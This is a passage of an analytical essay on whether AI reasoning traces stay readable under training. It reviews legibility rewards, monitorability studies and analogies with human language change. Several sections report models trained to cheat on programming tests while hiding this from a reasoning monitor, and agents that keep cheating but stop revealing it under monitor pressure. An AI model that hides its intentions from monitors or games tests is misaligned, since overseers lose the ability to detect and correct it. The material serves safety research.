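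A large model trained on hundreds of thousands of traces, as DeepSeek's was, is more like the people who could keep looking at the original. It has enough examples to learn a predecessor's odd uses of "watchers" or "illusions" along with its ordinary English. Very rare oddities might still disappear because the traces would contain too few examples of them.

Habits of readable writing can pass from model to model in the same way. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, expects this inheritance to make faults hard to correct, because companies train new models substantially on the output of earlier, flawed ones and may be unable to work out later how a fault arose.

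### Listeners who must understand

In the earlier experiments, tangram players kept their descriptions clear because a puzzled partner could object. Developers can imitate this feedback by basing part of the reward on whether a reader can understand the reasoning text.

DeepSeek's language consistency reward for R1 is the simplest example. It is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, and DeepSeek added it directly to the rest of the reward. If 50 words in a 1,000-word English trace are Chinese, this part of the reward is 0.95 instead of 1. DeepSeek tested it on a smaller model, which increasingly mixed languages during training without it. Adding the reward kept the language stable, hardly changed results in mathematics, and made those in programming slightly worse.

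This reward is cheap, but it ignores odd English. "Disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" would earn the full 1.

A reader that checks the argument is more demanding. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to play prover-verifier games on school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was right. A larger model, the prover, sometimes had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and sometimes wrong solutions that would fool it. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, so crude tricks stopped fooling it.

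Over several rounds, people with little time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. Rewarding a model only for correct answers had made its solutions harder for people to check. However, training for both correctness and clarity raised accuracy by only about half as much as training for correctness alone. That is a much bigger loss than DeepSeek's, but the game also required much more. Its solutions were also written for a reader, whereas a model's private reasoning contains false starts that a finished solution would leave out.

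*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning text. A fixed judge model sees the task and the reasoning but not the answer, and predicts whether the answer has a certain property, such as being deliberately wrong. The model being trained gets a reward of 4 if the judge correctly detects the property, −2 if the judge misses it or detects it when it is absent, and 0 if the judge correctly finds it absent. When the property is deliberate wrongness, the model therefore gets a higher reward for openly giving a wrong answer than for giving a right one that the judge clears. The paper acknowledges that the reward does not guarantee that the model will stay accurate.

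### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid using a judge. Their method, published in October, rewards reasoning text for being informative about the output that follows it. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt, and then calculates how probable each output would have been after each of the traces. The reward for a trace is

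(1 / tokens in the output) × [log(probability of the output after its own trace) − log(average probability of the output after all the traces)]

Suppose there are four traces, and an output of one token has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.25), or about 1.16 using natural logarithms. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward is 0, because its own trace makes it no more likely than the others do. The method also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of the traces, which concentrates training on the rest.

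A private code could also earn this reward, because the same model writes the text and calculates the probabilities. It might write "marigold" whenever it was about to cheat on a programming test and "tulip" whenever it was not. Anwar and colleagues guard against this by limiting how far the model's outputs after a given trace can depart from what the starting model would have produced after the same trace. The starting model doesn't connect marigolds with cheating, so the new code would be penalized. However, the safeguard helps preserve any private meanings the starting model already has, such as "watchers" for graders.

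The test most relevant to terse reasoning used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The researchers first trained it with a length penalty for 200 steps, then applied their method. A judge model scored each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and from 0 to 4 for coverage. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the output appears in the text. The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two scores.

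| Questions | Score before compression | Score after compression | Lost score recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On GPQA Diamond, the score rose from 3.48 to about 3.66 while the text stayed much shorter than the original. Scores from two other judge models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, rose by about the same amount on these questions. Scores recovered less on the other two sets, perhaps because the training questions came from the GPQA collection.

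These figures are weak evidence about wording. A trace with a legibility of 4 and a coverage of 3 scores 3.46, and so does a trace with a legibility of 3 and a coverage of 4. Coverage improved on all three sets of questions, so the model may mostly have restored missing steps. The initial loss was also small, at most a third of a point on a four-point scale. A plain reward for writing more tokens was competitive in this test, which suggests that much of the loss came from too few words.

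Length did not explain the results in a second experiment. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass programming tests by cheating while hiding this from a monitor that read only its reasoning. They then tried several remedies.

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Cheated | Solved honestly | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 53 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
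| Reward for length | 233 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Reward for informative text, no safeguard | 359 | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for informative text, with safeguard | 237 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating. The model's reasoning increasingly led it to write honest code. Without the safeguard, the model cheated least, but it also solved fewer problems and set off five times as many false alarms.

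More informative text can also be shorter. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the method cut the average length of a small DeepSeek model's reasoning from 482 tokens to 429. It also helped a monitor reading part of the reasoning predict whether the answer would be safe. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64% to 75%. Rewarding length lowered it to 59%.

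An earlier paper by the same group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), shows why this reward can't replace a listener. Reasoning helps a monitor only if it carries information about the output and the monitor can extract that information. Anwar and colleagues accept that legibility is a separate problem, and they leave open whether the gains would persist through further training.

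### When only the look improves

A reward for how the reasoning sounds is riskier, because a model can improve the text without changing its behavior. Suppose a grader deducts points when the reasoning includes "I will hard-code the expected answers". The model can avoid the deduction by solving the problem properly, or by hard-coding the answers and leaving out the sentence. If the problem is hard, the second option is easier, and the model still gets the reward for passing the tests.

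*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that agents behaved better when their reward included a monitor's assessment of their reasoning, as long as the training pressure was light. Under too much pressure, they kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models, advises developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train reasoning text to "look nice", all else equal.

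The effect does not always occur. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes earlier results as inconsistent, since the reasoning stayed legible under pressure in some experiments. The outcome probably depends largely on what the grader checks. Counting Chinese words, as DeepSeek did, does not reward a model for hiding a plan. A judge that scores clarity might also favor confident, orderly arguments, and so discourage the doubts and abandoned ideas that a monitor needs to see.

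### Published standards

Some trades have made their language brief without closing it to outsiders, by publishing the rules and training people in them. Air traffic control is a good example. "Wilco" means "I understand your message and will comply with it", and "squawk 4521" means "set your transponder to code 4521", where the transponder is the device that identifies the aircraft on radar. These phrases are as compact as private shorthand, but a Brazilian pilot and a Japanese controller who have never met can use them safely because both learned them from the same international standard.

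The standard sometimes uses more words to prevent misunderstanding. In 1989, a controller near Kuala Lumpur told a cargo flight to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The crew took "two" for "to", read back "four zero zero" and flew into a hill. The standard wording, "two thousand four hundred", is longer but can't be misheard in that way. Pilots also repeat important instructions so that the controller can catch mistakes, although this controller missed the crew's error.

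A word's meaning also can't change freely if outsiders are to understand it. In 1977, a captain at Tenerife began a take-off without clearance, and his airliner hit another, killing 583 people. His crew had radioed that they were "at take-off", which the controller apparently took to mean that they were waiting in position. Controllers now say "take-off" only when they give or cancel clearance for one, and otherwise say "departure".

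Simplified Technical English does a similar job for aircraft maintenance manuals, which many mechanics read in a second language. Its dictionary has roughly 900 approved words, and as far as possible each has one meaning. "Follow", for instance, means "come after" and not "obey". Writers can add the technical names they need. Sentences in instructions can have at most 20 words, and noun phrases at most three, which would rule out "pressure sensor calibration error". Writers may not drop words such as articles to shorten a sentence. In 1995, Shubert, Spyridakis and colleagues tested two maintenance procedures in ordinary and simplified versions, and the simplified language made the more complex procedure easier to understand.

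Developers could write a similar standard for reasoning text. It might allow clipped sentences but require a model to define each label at first use and to mark whether an action is a plan, a possibility or a request from the user. Fine-tuning on edited examples could teach the style, and a program could check some of the rules without judging the content. The standard would help with missing words and unknown terms, but less with private meanings, because a program can check that a word is on the approved list but not the sense in which the model uses it. Pilots and controllers have to keep practising their own standard to retain it, and a model that learned one before outcome-based training could lose it afterwards.

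### Is readable reasoning the default?

Informed observers disagree about what happens without these remedies. Bronson Schoen, who studied o3's changing vocabulary, thinks that outcome-based training normally causes at least some semantic drift unless developers act to prevent it. On this view, when a model reasons in clean, friendly English, there is reason to suspect that its developer has put pressure on the text, directly or through an earlier model. Schoen does not claim that models inevitably develop an alien language, and thinks that remedies that need few resources probably exist.

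Both nostalgebraist and *The unintelligibility is ours* give more weight to a model's starting point. They argue that if a model begins outcome-based training with readable habits, the training may simply build on them. They point out that o3's reasoning text is much stranger than that of many other companies' models, some of which are more capable. If o3's style were the default, nostalgebraist would expect another developer to have arrived at it by using a simple recipe and caring little about legibility. DeepSeek took roughly that approach with R1-Zero, whose text was hard to read but, in nostalgebraist's judgement, still clearer than o3's.

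Schoen replies that R1-Zero counts against them, since DeepSeek had to fine-tune the next model on cleaned-up examples to make its reasoning readable. For most of the other models, only the companies know what pressure they put on the reasoning text. nostalgebraist objects that this makes Schoen's theory impossible to test, because strange text confirms it and any clear text can be attributed to undisclosed fixes. The objection is fair, but the explanation based on "a good starting point" is also impossible to test unless someone says in advance which starting points are good.

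Anthropic's models are central to the argument because their reasoning has been unusually readable. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it stopped deliberately rewarding reasoning text before the Claude 4.5 models, but that it still trained those models on traces from earlier ones. Schoen thinks this shows that the effects of the earlier rewards persisted, while nostalgebraist thinks it shows that a good starting point can keep reasoning readable. Both can be right, since the earlier rewards may have produced the good starting point.

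Some of Anthropic's later training also accidentally exposed the models' reasoning to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research thinks that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. The chance of missing it would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have missed the smaller error at least 99% of the time.

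These accidents may not be the main reason Claude's reasoning reads as it does. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, mainly because Claude models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answers. If so, rewards for pleasant answers would affect the reasoning too.

OpenAI has also accidentally graded reasoning in several models of the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 families. It found no clear fall in monitorability but still aims to avoid such grading. Redwood Research considers this evidence mostly reassuring but describes an effect that the tests could have missed. A model might mention a dangerous goal in one trace in a thousand, lose reward each time, and learn to stop mentioning it. Its monitorability score would stay the same because the tests measure other things.

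The narrower part of Schoen's claim is well supported, since o3's words changed meaning during outcome-based training. Inferring recent pressure from clean text is less secure, because a model can inherit clean text. There is also some evidence that readability doesn't always decline by default. Xiong and colleagues found that small models became easier to monitor when the reward covered only answers and format. This evidence is limited because training on very hard problems brought almost no gain, and monitorability isn't the same as readable wording.

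An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a base model on edited traces and leave another copy unchanged, then give both the same long outcome-based training and track what their words mean. If only the unedited copy drifted, the starting point would matter most. If both drifted, Schoen's default would hold even after fine-tuning on edited traces. Outsiders can't work out the answer from existing models, because companies publish too little about them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should report, including how natural and how faithful the reasoning is, and finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each leave out at least one.

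## Whether the comparison with human language holds

The belief that reasoning text will become unreadable by default rests partly on an analogy with the history of languages. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a model for correct answers and often for short text.
2. Nothing in training rewards text that outsiders can understand.
3. Human languages became opaque when nothing made their speakers stay clear to outsiders.
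4. Training can reach ways of writing that suit the model as well as ordinary English does, or better.
5. Reasoning text will therefore become opaque.

The fullest popular statement of this argument is Andresen's January 2026 essay, which describes reasoning text as scratch paper that is in English only because the training data was. Andresen calls human readability a handicap, since English uses tokens on redundancy and ambiguity. Human languages resist pressure to drop these features because children have to learn them and strangers have to trade in them, but the essay argues that reasoning text has no children, merchants or lovers using it.

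Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a way of writing can suit a model better than ordinary English and still be readable. Algebra is shorter and more exact than prose, and millions of people can read it. The conclusion also requires that training favour ways of writing that outsiders can't follow. Sullivan and Koller's theorem proves only that a reward for correct answers permits drift.

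The claims about training are mostly right for the reward, but "nothing in training" is too strong. Developers fine-tune models on edited traces, and DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. Andresen accepts that such measures can work, and suspects that OpenAI's models became more legible after o3 because the company corrected them. But developers can drop these measures, so the argument still matters as a prediction of what would happen without them.

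### Old English

Andresen's main historical example is a sentence from the Old English translation of Boethius associated with King Alfred: "Gesælig bið se mon ðe mæg geseon ðone hlutran æwelm ðæs hehstan goodes". In modern English, this means "Blessed is the one who can see the clear fountain of the highest good". Most English speakers today can't read the original, although everyone in the intervening thousand years understood their own parents and children. Andresen attributes the change to speakers mumbling the unstressed endings of words until the endings disappeared. The Old English word for "the" has three forms in this sentence (*se*, *ðone* and *ðæs*) and had more than a dozen overall.

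Andresen uses Old English as a baseline, arguing that if a language changed this much while its speakers had to understand one another, a text without that constraint should change faster. English always had listeners, so it can't show directly what happens without them, and the argument holds only if the need to be clear was the main thing that slowed its change. Habit also slows change, since people mostly go on speaking as they learned to, and pretraining gives a model strong tendencies too.

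The example also has little to do with compression. Alfred's sentence has 13 words and 58 letters, and the modern version has 14 words and 56 letters. A modern reader struggles with the original mainly because the vocabulary is different. "Clear" and "fountain", which came from French, replaced *hlutran* and *æwelm*, and *gesælig* became "silly". One sentence can't represent a whole language, however.

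Contact with other languages may also explain the lost endings. In a passage quoted in Language Hat's *LOSING INFLECTIONS*, the linguist John McWhorter argues that languages usually keep or replace their endings, and tend to shed them only when many adults learn the language. For English, those adults would have been Norse-speaking settlers, who began arriving in the ninth century. In *古ノルド語との言語接触と屈折の衰退* (2012), hellog〜英語史ブログ, a Japanese blog on the history of English, describes a causal link between Norse and the lost endings as widely accepted.

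McWhorter points out in *John McWhorter responds* that most contact between languages only mixes them. Adult learners simplify a language only if there are so many of them that children grow up with the learners' version. The linguist Peter Trudgill estimates that the learners would have to make up roughly half of the speakers.

This explanation also has problems. In *What Did(n't) Happen to English?*, Allen (2023) examined another change that McWhorter had attributed to Norse, the loss of constructions like "they cut him the hair", meaning "they cut his hair". The construction was already declining in Old English, and contact with Norse can't explain the later evidence. The general theory that adult learners simplify languages has also done badly in recent comparisons of many languages.

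If contact did play a large part, however, the example supports the opposite conclusion. English would have lost its endings because outsiders were learning it, and the loss would have made it easier for them. Alfred's English is opaque to us only because we learned a later version.

Private notes, trade jargon and the names that tangram players agree on are better evidence for the third premise. In each case, people who didn't have to address outsiders became harder for outsiders to follow. This was mostly because they left words out and used special terms, though they kept the grammar of their ordinary language.

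### Llanito and the discussion at Language Hat

Andresen, who grew up near Gibraltar, compares reasoning text to Llanito, the local blend of Spanish and English. A Llanito speaker might tell someone to take an umbrella by saying "Llévate el brolly que it's raining cats and dogs". Speakers can use the word or phrase that fits best from either language, and Andresen thinks a model similarly picks whichever token fits best, "optimizing for its own convenience".

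Language Hat, a blog about languages, discussed the essay in a post titled *On Thinkish*. The blogger found much of it interesting but disliked the way Andresen writes about AI as a conscious agent with purposes, and many commenters agreed. The complaint is reasonable, but it affects Andresen's wording more than the argument. None of the five steps requires a model to want anything, because the training algorithm makes rewarded text more likely regardless.

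The comments on mixed languages are more useful. One commenter recalled a four-year-old with a Spanish father and an English mother who asked for "más pan con butter". The commenter thought the child preferred "butter" because it is shorter and easier to say than *mantequilla*. Another wrote that people who mix Spanish and English use whichever word comes to mind first.

These explanations make different predictions for reasoning text. If a model switches languages to save effort, the foreign words should take fewer tokens than the words they replace, but if it writes the most readily available word, they could be any length. Li and colleagues found that most of the switches they tested made no difference to the answer, which suggests availability explains many of them.

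A third commenter pointed out that people who know several languages usually try not to use words from the wrong one. A model reasoning for itself has no need to do this, so it could mix languages even if mixing had no benefit.

### Notations and denser English

The fourth premise, that training can find something as good as English or better, faces three objections. One is that people trying to solve a hard problem usually invent notation rather than a new language. Leibniz's dy/dx lets a mathematician write "if y = x², then dy/dx = 2x" and continue the page in ordinary prose. By contrast, Lojban, an artificial language designed to be less ambiguous than natural ones, has played no notable part in scientific discoveries.

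This comparison is weaker than it looks. Inventing a language is a long and separate project for a person, but a model can develop new usages without a plan, because every training update slightly changes how it uses many tokens.

Training can still reinforce only what the model already writes occasionally. Suppose a private code depends on ten unusual word choices, and the model makes each of them independently in 1% of attempts. In a round of 512 attempts, the number DeepSeek used, each choice would appear about five times, but all ten would appear together only about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The code could therefore develop only gradually, and each new choice would have to be useful, or at least harmless, before the rest existed.

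A short label for a condition in a proof passes this test, but a new kind of grammar probably doesn't, because a half-finished grammar would confuse the model. Traffic would suffer in a similar way if only a tenth of drivers moved to the other side of the road.

The remaining objection is that English can become much denser without becoming hard to read. The 25-word sentence "The reason that the program is not working appears to be that there are some keys in the table that occur more than one time" can be shortened to "Duplicate keys in the table break the program", which has eight words and is still a complete sentence that any programmer would understand. A length penalty can therefore remove a lot of text before a model has to give up ordinary English. But the penalty doesn't favour a complete sentence over a clipped or private one of the same length.

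Andresen's claim that English wastes tokens is half right. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that ambiguity makes a language more efficient, because speakers can reuse short words and leave out what the context makes clear. A language without ambiguity would need many more words and longer sentences. The paper mentions an artificial language, designed to remove ambiguity, that was too complicated for people to learn.

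Andresen's argument about redundancy is stronger. Some redundancy protects listeners against noise. If a listener misses the first two words of "The dog bit the man", the position of "the man" after the verb still shows that something bit him. In a language that puts the verb last, the remaining words would be "the man bit", and he could be either the biter or the victim. A model reads its tokens exactly as it wrote them, so it needs less of this protection. It may still benefit from some, since it occasionally samples a wrong token and has to detect the mistake.

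### Opacity without a new language

Defenders of the argument can accept all of this, because reasoning text can become opaque without becoming a new language. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "March is dry, so park the auditor," where "March" is a pump that failed in March, "dry" means that its sensor data is missing, "park" means to postpone and "the auditor" is a checking program. The grammar is normal and every word is familiar, but an outsider needs four definitions to understand the sentence.

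In *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, Belshaw discusses the card-puzzle text from Claude Mythos 5 and recalls the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that a private language is impossible. Belshaw is tempted to call the text compression rather than language.

Wittgenstein was concerned with words for sensations that only the speaker could know, so nothing could establish whether the speaker was using them correctly. The terms in the card puzzle apparently refer to cards and moves that anyone could see, and misusing one could lose the game. They are private only in that nobody has explained them. The text may be compression, but that doesn't make it easier to monitor.

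The other reply is that training changes language much faster than generations of speakers do. Andresen writes that training "can be very, very fast" but gives no figures. A thousand years of English is about 40 generations, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of training. These numbers aren't comparable, because a child learns a whole language from scratch, while a training round only adjusts what the model has already learned.

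Better evidence comes from o3, which began to use words such as "watchers" differently within a single training run. This supports the reply for vocabulary, but nobody has reported a comparable change in a model's grammar. Training can also repair a text quickly, as DeepSeek's fine-tuning of R1 showed.

### How a model differs from a speaker

| | People in conversation | A model reasoning |
|---|---|---|
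| What takes effort | Time and articulation | Tokens, if there is a length penalty |
| Who has to understand | Other people | The model itself |
| How a new usage spreads | From one speaker to another | To every copy at once |
| What the language is for | Communication, and perhaps thought | Reaching an answer |

One of the main causes of change in human languages is that speakers save effort by shortening sounds. Andresen notes that "I am going to want to" can shrink to "I'mma wanna". Models don't pronounce tokens, so tokens can't wear down in this way. Reasoning text can still lose words such as "the", replace words or change their meanings, but it should not go through the gradual erosion of sounds that reshaped English grammar.

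Without a separate listener, a model has to clear up only the confusions that affect its own work. It would still need to show whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog if the answer depended on it, but it has less need to show a monitor whether "delete failing test" is a plan or a rejected idea.

Shared weights (the parameters that every copy of a model has in common) remove another obstacle to change. A person who coins a word has to explain it to others or give it up, but when training changes how a model uses a word, every copy changes at once without needing an explanation.

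But the same weights also have to handle contracts, medical questions and conversations with users. If "drains" took on a special meaning everywhere, the model would make mistakes about plumbing. This should discourage a general change in a word's meaning, but it wouldn't prevent a special meaning in one kind of task, just as "mouse" can mean a computer device in an office and still mean an animal in a pet shop. Mythos 5 similarly kept its card jargon separate.

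### Language for thought and language for communication

Human language may have evolved under pressures that don't apply to reasoning text. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that people use language mainly to communicate and don't need it to think. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still do mathematics, reason about causes and understand what someone else believes. In healthy people, the brain areas that process language are largely inactive during such tasks. Conversely, people with some genetic disorders, such as Williams syndrome, have nearly typical language despite an intellectual disability.

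In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) extended this work to logic. They scanned healthy adults and found that the language areas responded little or not at all to the demands of logical reasoning. They also tested two patients whose aphasia was so severe that they had trouble telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin".

The patients saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to work out the rule, such as reversing the order. One patient found 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, about as many as people without brain damage. The sample is small because such severe aphasia is rare, but even one clear case shows that an adult can reason this way with very little language. These results don't show whether children need language to learn to reason.

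If communication shaped human language, reasoning text that communicates with nobody lacks much of what kept human language orderly, which supports Andresen. But if people don't reason in words, reasoning has never been the main influence on any human language, so the history of languages can't show what kind of language it would produce.

Lupyan et al. (2026) dispute this view in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, arguing that thought can depend on language even if the two use separate brain areas. People learn categories more easily when the categories have names, and people without number words have trouble keeping track of exact quantities. Some patients with aphasia also do worse on reasoning tests that contain no words. Lupyan et al. also compare inner speech to the reasoning text that improves AI models' answers.

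Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke can damage neighbouring brain areas along with the language areas, so a patient may lose both abilities even if neither depends on the other. They accept that words can help people think by storing intermediate results, but note that digits and diagrams can too.

Both sides therefore allow for using words to record a result and come back to it, which is the use that most resembles reasoning text. This doesn't require a full language, since any mark the writer can use later will do. Kean and colleagues also consider ordinary language too vague and ambiguous for formal reasoning. They cite experiments in which AI systems performed much better after translating problems into formal logic and passing them to a separate solver. This is good evidence that a model can sometimes improve on English, but anyone who has studied logic can read the translations.

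A very different criticism comes from the tradition of the linguist Noam Chomsky. Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, argues that language creates thoughts instead of merely expressing them, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. If so, human language should already suit a reasoner with no audience, and a model would have less to gain by abandoning it. But the argument is mainly philosophical, and Watumull uses "language" to mean an abstract system in the mind, which could stay the same even if the written text became unreadable.

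The architecture of a standard transformer forces long reasoning into text, whether or not people need words to think.

### A community that talks only about chess

A thought experiment from an online debate about reasoning text helps show where the two sides disagree. In it, English speakers settle on an island, and for centuries they and their descendants talk only about chess.

Those who expect reasoning text to become opaque would predict that visitors couldn't follow the islanders' language. The islanders would coin words for thousands of positions and plans that now take a sentence to describe. Chess players already say "zugzwang" when a player has to move but every move makes things worse. Ordinary words would also take on chess meanings, so that a "hungry" rook might be one with no open line to move along. Words for weather or money would fall out of use. On this view, rewarding a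 model for solving one kind of problem changes its language in the same way, but much faster.

Sceptics would expect the islanders to speak a dialect of English with a huge chess vocabulary. The islanders would use compact notation, such as "Nf3" for moving a knight to f3, but would still need sentences to say why a move is bad or what the opponent might do next. Their children would have to learn the language from a limited number of examples, which would help keep it regular. A visitor with a board and a list of terms could learn to follow a game.

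The island comparison leaves out some of what makes a model unusual. The islanders have listeners and children, which should keep their language clearer than a model's reasoning, but they have only one subject, which should make their vocabulary more specialised. A closer comparison would be a single islander who plays alone, keeps notes that only identical twins will read, and spends part of each day answering letters from abroad in plain English. That islander's notes could become very strange while the letters stayed clear.

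Both sides expect new terms and changed meanings, so finding more of these in reasoning text would not show which side is right. They disagree about whether an outsider with a list of definitions could understand the text. Researchers could test this by compiling such a list from some of a model's traces and giving it to readers with new traces on the same kind of problem. If the readers could follow the new traces, the model would be using jargon within English. If they couldn't, despite knowing the terms and understanding the problem, something other than vocabulary must also have changed.
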